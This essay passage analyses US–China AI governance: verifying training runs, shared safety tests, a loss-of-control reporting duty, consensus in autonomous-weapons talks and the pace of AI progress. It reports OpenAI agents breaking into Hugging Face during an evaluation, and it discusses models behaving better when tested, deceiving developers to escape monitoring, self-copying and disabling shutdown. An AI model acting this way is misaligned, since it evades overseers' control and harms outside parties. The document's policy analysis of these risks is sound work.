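**Declaring large training runs.** A company would declare the size and purpose of a training run before starting it. During the run, it would regularly save the model's parameters and give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each saved copy, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Inspectors could later choose a stretch of the run at random, repeat it from one saved copy to the next, and compare the result with the later copy's fingerprint. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a scheme of this kind.

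Declarations of training runs would be much more useful alongside a chip count. If a company had 300,000 registered chips and its declared runs accounted for 200,000, it would have to explain how it had used the other 100,000. Inspectors could also check a declaration by repeating part of the run, but they would need the training data and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. They could protect those secrets by working in a sealed facility, on computers that both governments had examined, and reporting only whether the results matched, but no such facility exists.

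Declarations also miss models that become dangerous without a large training run. A laboratory can distil abilities from a stronger model, and training methods keep improving. If the computing needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today will take about 10²⁶ in two years, well below the threshold. The governments would have to lower the threshold regularly, and each reduction would cover more companies.

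Both countries could put their models through the same tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a pathogen or escaping from a controlled environment. In 2025 two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, tried something similar. They tested each other's publicly available models for dangerous behaviour and published the results, without handing over any parameters. Tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, which a chip count cannot do. But a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, and a company can submit a safer version than the one its own engineers use.

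Some of the tests must also be kept secret. A detailed test on biological weapons contains knowledge that governments want to keep from everyone, and a rival could use poor scores on a cyber defence test to choose where to attack. Washington already has an advantage in testing, because American officials can examine China's open-weight models without China's agreement. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents based on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. Chinese officials cannot examine closed American models in the same depth, so a mutual arrangement would give them access they do not have now.

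The United States and China could not yet verify an agreement to limit training with much confidence unless each gave the other's inspectors more access than either has ever offered on AI. Common tests are the easiest of the four to start, and the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could lead to them.

### What researchers can share

Scientists from the two countries have reached more agreement than their governments have. At an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers proposed, among other red lines, that no AI system should copy itself without human approval or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which researchers from both countries helped write, sets out priorities for safety research and argues that even competitors have an interest in sharing some of it.

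*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, assesses which safety research rivals can share without advancing dangerous capabilities, revealing sensitive information or giving a partner an opportunity to do harm. The paper finds that research on verification and shared protocols is suitable. This makes sense, because a method for proving the size of a training run does not make the model more capable, and both sides must understand it before either will trust it. Techniques for making models follow instructions are harder to share, since they also improve products and weapons.

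*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compared more than 40 official and company policy documents from the two countries in their original languages and found substantial overlap in concerns about the reliability and transparency of AI systems. The similar language gives negotiators some definitions to start from, though it does not prove that the two sides have similar intentions.

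Governments still restrict these contacts. When the United States and China renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, they limited it to basic research, and American officials said it would not support work on critical and emerging technologies such as AI. Researchers mostly meet through universities and private institutes. One such institute, the Brookings Institution in Washington, hosted a discussion in October 2026 of practical ways to conduct the new dialogue (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

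### A duty to report loss-of-control incidents

The two governments could turn the new channel into a shared duty to report serious incidents in which developers lose control of an AI system. They would need a definition of such incidents that both could apply. For example, a developer could be required to report when its system, without authorisation, enters someone else's computer, copies itself to hardware the developer does not control, or disables the means of shutting it down.

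The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would clearly meet this definition. They might not meet the narrower American one, because officials could decide that an attack on one software company did not threaten national security. Some domestic laws are narrower still. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, but only where this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

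The agreement would also need deadlines for reporting incidents. A company might have 24 hours to tell its own government, which would then have 48 hours to tell the other. Both countries already have reporting deadlines they could build on. California's SB 53 allows 15 days in most cases and 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give network operators only hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents.

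The report could be short. The receiving government needs to know when the incident began, how the system got out, what it did, whether it is still running and what traces it leaves on a computer, but not the model's parameters, code or training data. In the Hugging Face case, a description of the intrusion would have let Chinese companies search their networks for the same agents while the attack was still going on.

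Enforcement is difficult because the government that should report an incident usually knows more about it than the government that should receive the report. Suppose a government loses 2 points from the embarrassment of admitting an incident and 6 points if it is caught hiding one. If the chance of discovery is one in four, hiding the incident loses it 1.5 points on average, so it will keep quiet. If the chance is one in two, the average loss rises to 3 points, so it will report. The threshold in this example is a one in three chance of discovery.

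Incidents that reach other people's computers are the most likely to become known, because the victims have their own records. Similarly, in 1986 a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. If an AI system escapes its controls but never leaves its developer's network, it produces no such evidence abroad, and each country would depend largely on the other's whistleblowers and its own spies.

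The governments could also make honest reporting less risky for companies by promising to keep reports confidential and not to use them as grounds for sanctions. The second promise would matter a good deal to Moonshot or DeepSeek, since details of how a Chinese model behaved might strengthen the American case that it was distilled from an American one. Washington would probably find that promise hard to make while it is accusing both companies of theft.

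A well-designed channel is of little use if nobody answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular use might help. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow exchange test messages every hour, and American and Chinese officials could likewise begin with drills and reports of minor incidents. They would then learn whether they define "incident" the same way before a serious one occurred.

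## How consensus works, and the talks on autonomous weapons

A reporting channel between Washington and Beijing needs two governments to agree, but most proposals for global AI norms need many more, which usually means deciding by consensus. The longest test of consensus on AI has been the attempt to write rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 members.

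### What consensus means

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines consensus as "the absence of any formal objection", so members don't have to vote for a text or support it. The World Trade Organization's founding agreement uses a similar definition but counts only objections from members present at the meeting.

| Rule | What a text needs | Who can stop it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No formal objection from anyone present | Any participant |
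| Unanimity | A vote in favour from every participant | Any participant, even by abstaining |
| Majority vote | More votes for than against, or a set share such as two-thirds | Nobody |
| Security Council resolution | Nine votes out of fifteen, and no permanent member against | Any of the permanent five |

Consensus allows a reluctant government to stay silent and explain itself afterwards, whereas unanimity requires it to say yes. In 2011 Lebanon allowed the Security Council to issue a presidential statement on Syria and then dissociated itself from it, but the statement still stood.

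The Council votes on resolutions but issues presidential statements and press statements only by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Major types of actions taken by the Security Council*. Latvia or Panama, neither of which has a veto, could therefore block a statement on its own but not a resolution. The complaint about consensus applies only to the statements, and switching from consensus to voting would not stop a permanent member from vetoing a resolution.

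Vetoes in the Security Council are public. *Untied Nations?* (Chesterman, 2025) cites an American count from 2022, by which Russia had cast 26 vetoes since 2009, China 12 and the United States four. The United States has since cast at least six over Gaza alone. In April 2022 the General Assembly decided to hold a debate within ten days of any veto. Permanent members can also get their way by threatening a veto, and those threats are harder to count. In a body that works only by consensus, nearly all blocking happens through similar threats.

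### How states write a consensus text

The chair usually writes the first draft, trying to combine the delegations' opening positions. The delegations then go through it line by line and put disputed words in square brackets, often with rival versions side by side. A sentence might read "States [shall] [should] keep human control over the use of force [where feasible]". "Shall" would create a duty, "should" would only make a recommendation, and "where feasible" would let each state claim exceptions. The chair has to remove every bracket before the text can pass.

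Much of this bargaining takes place in private. The chair asks the objectors what they could accept and takes the answer to the other side. Negotiators usually remove a bracket by choosing the weaker word, adding a qualifier, deleting the paragraph, or finding a phrase that each side can read as it likes. Supporters of a stronger text tend to give way first, because they want a result and the objectors may be content without one.

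On the last day, often late at night, the chair presents a clean text and asks for objections. If there are none, the chair brings down the gavel and the text becomes the agreed view of everyone in the room. If somebody objects, the meeting may end with only a decision to meet again.

A simple model shows how much power consensus gives the most reluctant state. Suppose a rule can be anything from 0, which leaves the law as it is, to 10, a complete ban, and that each state prefers outcomes closer to its own favourite. Most states favour 8, but one favours 1. That state will accept anything up to 2, because 2 is no further from 1 than 0 is. The chair therefore cannot get agreement on anything above 2, even though a majority vote would produce 8. If the reluctant state favours 0, it prefers the existing law to any new rule, and the chair can offer it only concessions on another subject.

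In the first case the reluctant state may never have to object. Everyone knows roughly what it will accept, so the chair drafts a text at 2, and the record shows that all the states agreed. An outsider could not tell from the record which states wanted 8 and which held out for 1.

Consensus is also harder to reach in a larger group. If each of the CCW's 128 members had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, independently of the others, the chance that nobody would object would be about 28 per cent (0.99¹²⁸). For the fifteen members of the Security Council, it would be 86 per cent. Real objections are not independent, and on autonomous weapons they have come mostly from the same few governments.

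### Reasons for using consensus

Several governments defended consensus in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference, which takes place about every five years. Singapore argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build autonomous weapons stayed out of it, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. India valued the CCW for bringing the major military powers together with a wider membership. South Korea and Japan made similar points. South Africa wanted negotiations to begin at once, but it too warned against moving them to another forum.

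Consensus keeps powerful states in the talks because they know that nothing can pass without them. This is very close to the argument that AI norms need China and the other main rivals. Anyone who wants to abandon consensus because it is slow, but still wants those states to take part, has to find another reason for them to stay.

The best precedent for consensus is the CCW's ban on blinding lasers. Members adopted it in 1995, before the weapons were widely used, and China, Russia and the United States later joined it. None of the three has joined the bans on landmines or cluster munitions, which other states negotiated outside the CCW.

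Supporters also expect governments to comply more readily with a text they helped to write. That is plausible, but compliance may also be high because the text requires very little. Chesterman recalls an argument by the legal scholar Eric Posner, who imagined a society whose law requires people to eat at least once a day. Everybody obeys, and the law changes nothing. Similarly, if states weaken a rule on autonomous weapons until every army already satisfies it, every army can comply without changing what it does.

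A new CCW protocol (a separate agreement attached to the main treaty) binds only the states that ratify it, however the members adopt it. This weakens the third common reason for requiring consensus, that it protects states from obligations they have not accepted. Consensus does let a state stop others from writing a rule that might later embarrass it. Governments care about this, since the mine ban influenced American practice for years even though the United States had not signed it. But avoiding embarrassment is much less important than avoiding unwanted legal duties.

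### The talks from 2014 to 2023

The talks on autonomous weapons began with a four-day informal meeting of experts in Geneva in May 2014. Two more followed, in 2015 and 2016. The CCW's members then created a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, which first met in November 2017, chaired by an Indian diplomat. It should have started that August, but there was no money for the session because several governments had not paid their contributions.

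Much of the early work went into defining autonomous weapons. For decades, some armies have used defensive guns and missiles that can pick out and fire at incoming targets by themselves. A broad definition would cover these, while a narrow one might cover only machines that nobody has built.

China chose a very narrow definition. In 2018 it said that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper it called a system "unacceptable" if it had five characteristics:

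- it carries enough force to kill
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets
- it can learn from its surroundings and expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

The natural reading of the definition is that a weapon must meet all five criteria to be banned. A swarm of drones that hunted soldiers without further orders would not be banned if its operators could call it back. Few armies would want a weapon they could not aim or stop, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so China could support this ban and give up almost nothing.

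The same paper described "acceptable" systems, which may be highly autonomous but which people can suspend at any time and use in accordance with the laws of war. This leaves a large gap between the two categories, and many of the hard cases would probably fall into it. For example, a drone that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but cannot be recalled after launch is not "unacceptable", because it does not kill indiscriminately, but it is not "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it.

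In November 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirmed that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people, not machines, remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding and prohibit no particular weapon. At the December 2021 Review Conference, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Russia, India and the United States were among those opposed, and the members agreed only to keep talking.

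Two years later the members gave the expert group a more specific mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The last phrase let both states that wanted a treaty and states that wanted voluntary guidelines accept the mandate. It was the group's first three-year mandate, and members wanted the work finished before the end of 2025 if possible, according to Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch government page.

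### The rolling text

The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. He drafted what delegates called the rolling text, a single document he revised after each round of talks. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. The group continued its talks for another year. In March 2026 the chair told Al-Monitor (2026) that governments would realistically miss Guterres's end-of-year deadline for a treaty.

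The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Members had agreed on a description of the weapons, a description that the American delegate said had "long eluded" them. They had also agreed that soldiers need to exercise human judgment and control to comply with the laws of war, and that states should take steps to reduce risks and keep people accountable. In den Bosch called the outcome monumental.

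Much had been cut from the text, though. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Brazil regretted the removal of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which had been in every earlier version, and said that the members had diluted the language on prohibitions. Cuba regretted the loss of ethical considerations, and Mexico wanted firmer provisions on testing and on preventing bias. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the report a good enough foundation for a treaty.

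At the preparatory meeting a week later, the main powers explained what they wanted next. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. It wanted the group to remain a place for discussion. The United States asked for more meeting time, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply existing law. India supported further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology or creating a second set of rules in another forum. China said only that it supported the continued development of rules and hoped for a mandate everyone could accept.

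### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair its talks on autonomous weapons, had proposed in October that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, meeting for fifteen days in each of two years. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish a year sooner. Magnus Løvold covers the talks for the newsletter Spoiler Alert and plainly favours a treaty, but his articles give the most detailed account of how the wording changed.

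The Review Conference lost time at the start to a dispute over observers' speaking rights, which was unrelated to autonomous weapons. The European Union attends CCW meetings as an observer and often uses its speaking time to condemn Russia's war in Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day, and wanted any member to be able to stop them if they became political. The week before, it had refused to approve the agendas of two other CCW meetings unless these conditions were met, and both meetings ended without an agenda, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* (2026). The United States also objected to Russia's conditions. On the first day of the Review Conference, Russia blocked its agenda too.

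Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a clear majority supported Schialer's proposal early in the week of talks.

| Time | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | In brackets, "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
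| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then a mixed instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

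Nobody seemed sure what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. By 2 a.m. the majority had already dropped the promise that the result would be binding. Russia still refused. It reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November.

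The members told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether it should be binding once the group has drafted it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. There has been some progress since 2023, because the group now has to write an instrument and not only its elements, but states still have not decided the instrument's legal status.

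Accounts differ on who was to blame. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, focuses on Russia. Jurist and Løvold also blame the United States, with reason, since it preferred voluntary norms and had voted with Russia in October against a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. It is unknown whether the United States would have blocked the 2 a.m. text on its own. Russia's open refusal meant that it did not have to decide, which is another way consensus hides what governments want.

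China was not among the five countries that voted against the October resolution, and neither Jurist nor Løvold names it as an obstacle in November. Years earlier, China had helped to narrow the subject by proposing a definition that would cover hardly any real weapons. Still, Russia and the United States did more than China to prevent a treaty on the AI question that states have negotiated longest.

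### Whether the rule or the disagreement caused the delay

The consensus rule prevented the conference from starting negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 had voted for Schialer's proposal, it would have passed even under a two-thirds rule, which requires 86 of the 128 members. Some states that were only open to the idea might have abstained, but a simple majority would have needed far fewer votes.

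The rule also caused delays beyond those due to the disagreement over weapons. Russia could hold up the conference over the European Union's speaking time because the CCW cannot settle procedural disputes by majority vote. In the Security Council, a procedural vote could have settled the matter. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the CCW, described similar tactics in late 2025, including refusals to confirm the rules of procedure and to admit observers. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has "gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible".

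But members banned blinding lasers under the same rule in 1995, and in 2003 they adopted a protocol on unexploded munitions left after wars. They have not agreed on a new protocol since. Members could pass those two because no major military power was determined to stop them. Armies expect much more from autonomous weapons, and Russia told the September meeting that it saw large advantages in them. No voting rule would make Russia or the United States ratify a treaty that it thinks would weaken its forces.

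Some of the delay came from how little the expert group met. It held thirty days of formal meetings over its three-year mandate, although its chair also held many informal consultations. A body that meets for two weeks a year would be slow under any decision-making rule. The United States, which opposed a treaty, asked for more sessions, while Panama, which wanted one, suggested cutting them to five days a year if the group was only going to repeat itself. More meetings would have helped with difficult technical questions, such as when an army should review a weapon again after modifying its software, but they would not have changed the Russian delegation's instructions.

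Consensus is therefore the main reason that the willing states have not begun to negotiate a treaty in the CCW. A vote would have let them start, but it would not have bound Russia and the United States, which have accepted no new limits mainly because they disagree with them.

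## Whether slow agreement is too slow for AI

In Geneva the consensus rule let a few states stop the rest from starting to negotiate. People who argue that consensus is too slow for AI are making a larger claim, because they would expect such talks to fail even if everyone in the room eventually agreed. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*, written after the Council's 2025 debate, describes AI as one of the technologies that "evolve faster than diplomatic consensus can form". Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

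1. Broad international agreements take about a decade.
2. AI changes greatly in much less time than that.
3. Rules written for an older technology fail when the technology changes.
4. So processes of this kind cannot govern AI.

The third premise is the weakest, because how quickly a rule goes out of date depends largely on how its authors write it.

### How long four agreements took

A treaty usually binds nobody until a set number of states have ratified it, meaning they have formally accepted it through their own domestic procedures. The wait for these ratifications therefore comes on top of the time spent negotiating.

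| Agreement | Talks began | Text agreed | In force | Negotiating | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 9 months | 1 year 4 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | December 1971 | March 1975 | 2 years 5 months | 3 years 3 months |
| UN norms for state conduct in cyberspace | July 2004 | June 2015 | Not applicable (voluntary) | 10 years 11 months | None |
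| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | 12 years 6 months | 4 years 7 months |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. UN talks on the ozone layer began in January 1982 and first produced a framework convention that set no limits. If those talks are included, the Montreal Protocol took five years and eight months. Russia proposed the first General Assembly resolution on information security in 1998, six years before the first expert group met. Even so, only two of the four took about a decade to negotiate, and the Mine Ban Treaty took fourteen months from invitation to signature.

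Negotiators at first treated biological and chemical weapons as one subject. In 1969 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first because they looked easier. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States that November, and in 1971 the Soviet Union stopped insisting on a joint treaty. The negotiators saved a great deal of time by leaving out inspections. They also promised to keep working on chemical weapons "with a view to reaching early agreement", but governments didn't sign the chemical weapons convention until almost 21 years later.

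Inspection accounts for much of the difference. The Chemical Weapons Convention opens chemical plants to routine visits and lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. The Soviet Union accepted such inspections only in 1987. The biological convention's speed also had a drawback. The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining, as President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

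This suggests that how long an AI agreement takes depends on what it covers. Governments could probably agree on Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons as quickly as they agreed on the biological convention, since hardly any would openly defend the practice. A limit on training frontier models would need inspectors in data centres, so the chemical convention is the better guide to how long it would take.

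The cyberspace norms took four rounds of talks among small groups of government experts. The first group failed in 2005, and the fourth agreed in 2015 on eleven voluntary norms, one of which asks states not to knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure. The General Assembly endorsed them on 23 December 2015. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and a Russian expert had been in the group that agreed on the norms. Finishing the norms five years earlier would probably not have prevented the attack.

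Governments can shorten the wait for a treaty to take effect when they write its text. The Montreal Protocol was set to take effect on 1 January 1989 if eleven states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it by then. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications and then another 180 days. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, by contrast, has still not entered into force.

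Four well-known agreements are not a representative sample, and they leave out talks that produced no agreement. "About a decade" is a fair guess for an agreement that needs intrusive inspections or that deep rivals negotiate without much urgency, but a poor one for a simple ban or a subject where the main producers' governments want a deal.

### How fast AI is changing

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. It pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent. An agent tends to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve that can be written as

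P = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β),

where P is the chance that the agent succeeds, *t* is the time a person needs, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. That length of task, *h*, is the agent's time horizon.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that time horizons on METR's tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached about 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025.

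If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles about 3.3 times a year and becomes roughly ten times longer. A decade would contain 33 doublings, which would multiply 27 hours by 2³³, or about 8.6 billion. The result is some 230 billion hours, or 116 million years of full-time work. Nobody could time a person on such a task, and it is hard to say what the task would be, so the trend cannot be used to forecast what AI will do in 2036.

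Small differences in the assumed rate also compound over a decade. METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would double 17 times in ten years and grow about 131,000-fold, roughly 65,000 times less than at the faster rate.

The second premise doesn't need a ten-year projection, though. At the current rate, the horizon would double two and a half times in the nine months that diplomats spent on the Montreal Protocol, making it nearly six times longer. Over the two years for which states have just extended the talks on autonomous weapons, it would grow about a hundredfold, or elevenfold at the older, slower rate. At either rate, the models available when such talks end would be very different from those the negotiators knew at the start.

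The rate seems fairly solid. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons were much less certain, because a consistent error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

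That makes forecasting hard even over a few months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too low, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, so the January guess now looks rather good. Still, a diplomat who asked her for advice in both January and March would have received two quite different answers.

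### What the measure leaves out

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an AI agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does the horizon mean that an agent can do everything a person could do in 27 hours. The human times come from people new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who already knew the code would often be quicker.

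A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 50 per cent of the time on tasks of that length. If β is 1, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of a little under 7 hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. This value of β is assumed for illustration, and METR thinks it would need many more tasks to measure 99 per cent reliability properly. Still, reliability affects which dangers arrive first, because a hospital cannot use a system that fails half the time, whereas a criminal who can retry an attack may find it good enough.

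METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, unlike most work. The November update added some tasks that need judgement. For one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures since developers released the first reasoning models in 2024, but warns that it may not extend to work that is hard to check.

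Successive doublings of an AI system's time horizon may not be equally difficult, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Long tasks are also the least well measured. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January 2026 set that were supposed to take more than eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest.

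The sharpest criticism comes from records of AI at work inside the companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from OpenAI and Google with estimates that forecasters had extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would equal about five doublings, or a delay of a year and a half, which would make little difference to a ten-year negotiation. But Naam also finds that the gap grew between June and October, so AI may be improving more slowly at real work than the forecasts assume.

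The second premise still holds in a narrower form. AI is improving very quickly at tasks with checkable answers, including writing software and breaking into computers, the abilities that worried the Security Council in September. There is much less evidence that it is improving as quickly at work that depends on judgement.

### How fast society changes

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly but expect its effects on society to come more slowly. People and organisations have to change how they work first, and in their view this limits the pace more than the technology does. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but they write that the clinical trials that follow take years. Two of the three had compared AI to electricity and the internet in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal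 Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

If the three researchers are right, negotiators working on AI in hiring, schools or hospitals have more time than METR's figures suggest. Lawmakers would be trying to keep up with employers and hospital managers, whose pace is unlikely to double every few months. The researchers also put much of their hope in resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, and a country can build much of that without a treaty.

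Their argument is much less reassuring about loss of control. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation, before any customer or regulator had to adapt to them. A terrorist group could misuse a model without reorganising an industry, though it would still have to obtain materials and do laboratory work. For these dangers, the relevant pace is closer to that of the growth in AI capabilities, which METR measures.

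Kapoor and colleagues might answer that agents still cannot do the open-ended research that could make AI progress explosive, since expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote for one of their tests. That is a good reason to doubt the most dramatic forecasts, but it doesn't show that negotiators have ten years, because the break-in at Hugging Face didn't require the ability to do such research.

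### Rules that go out of date

A famous case supports the third premise. In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine into the French lines. The negotiators had tied the ban to one way of delivering gas, so Germany could argue that it had not broken the ban because it had fired no projectiles.

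The Biological Weapons Convention has aged much better. It bans biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" if their type or quantity has no peaceful justification. Negotiators finished the text in 1971, two years before scientists first used genetic engineering to move genes between organisms. The ban still covered engineered pathogens, and it would cover a virus that a government designed with AI, because it depends on what the agent is for.

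Slow negotiation can leave some AI rules out of date, but not others. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators had to add one before they settled the text in December 2023. A ban on operating AI systems that their developers cannot shut down would not have needed such an addition.

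The rules that are easiest to verify are often the ones that need replacing soonest. A limit of 10²⁷ operations is much easier to verify than a promise to keep control of an AI system, but it goes out of date as training methods improve. Other states often can't check durable rules like that promise. Inspectors have nothing to count, and they may discover that a developer has broken the promise only when the system escapes.

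The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, and it also lists particular chemicals whose makers must declare them and admit inspectors. In March 2018, attackers whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury. Novichoks were not on the lists. Members added them in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. That was slow, but the general ban covered Novichoks the whole time.

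### How the Montreal Protocol speeds up its own changes

The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure, called an adjustment, for tightening limits on chemicals that it already covers:

1. Panels of experts review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years.
2. A member proposes a new limit or an earlier deadline, and all members receive the proposal at least six months before they meet.
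3. The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. Six months after members receive formal notice of the decision, it binds all of them. Nobody has to ratify it.

Members have used the procedure repeatedly. The 1987 text required them only to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In London in June 1990 they agreed to stop using them altogether by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, just over five years after the original agreement, they moved the deadline for richer countries to the start of 1996.

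At the London meeting, members also adopted an ordinary amendment to bring new chemicals under the protocol. The adjustment took effect in March 1991, a little over eight months after the meeting. The amendment had to wait for ratifications and took effect in August 1992, more than two years after the meeting, and it bound only the states that had ratified it.

An AI agreement could use adjustments for the parts that go out of date fastest. Its main text might require developers to test any model with dangerous abilities and report any loss of control, while members could adjust the computing threshold, the list of tests and the deadlines. Similarly, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, and the European Commission can change that threshold without proposing a new law.

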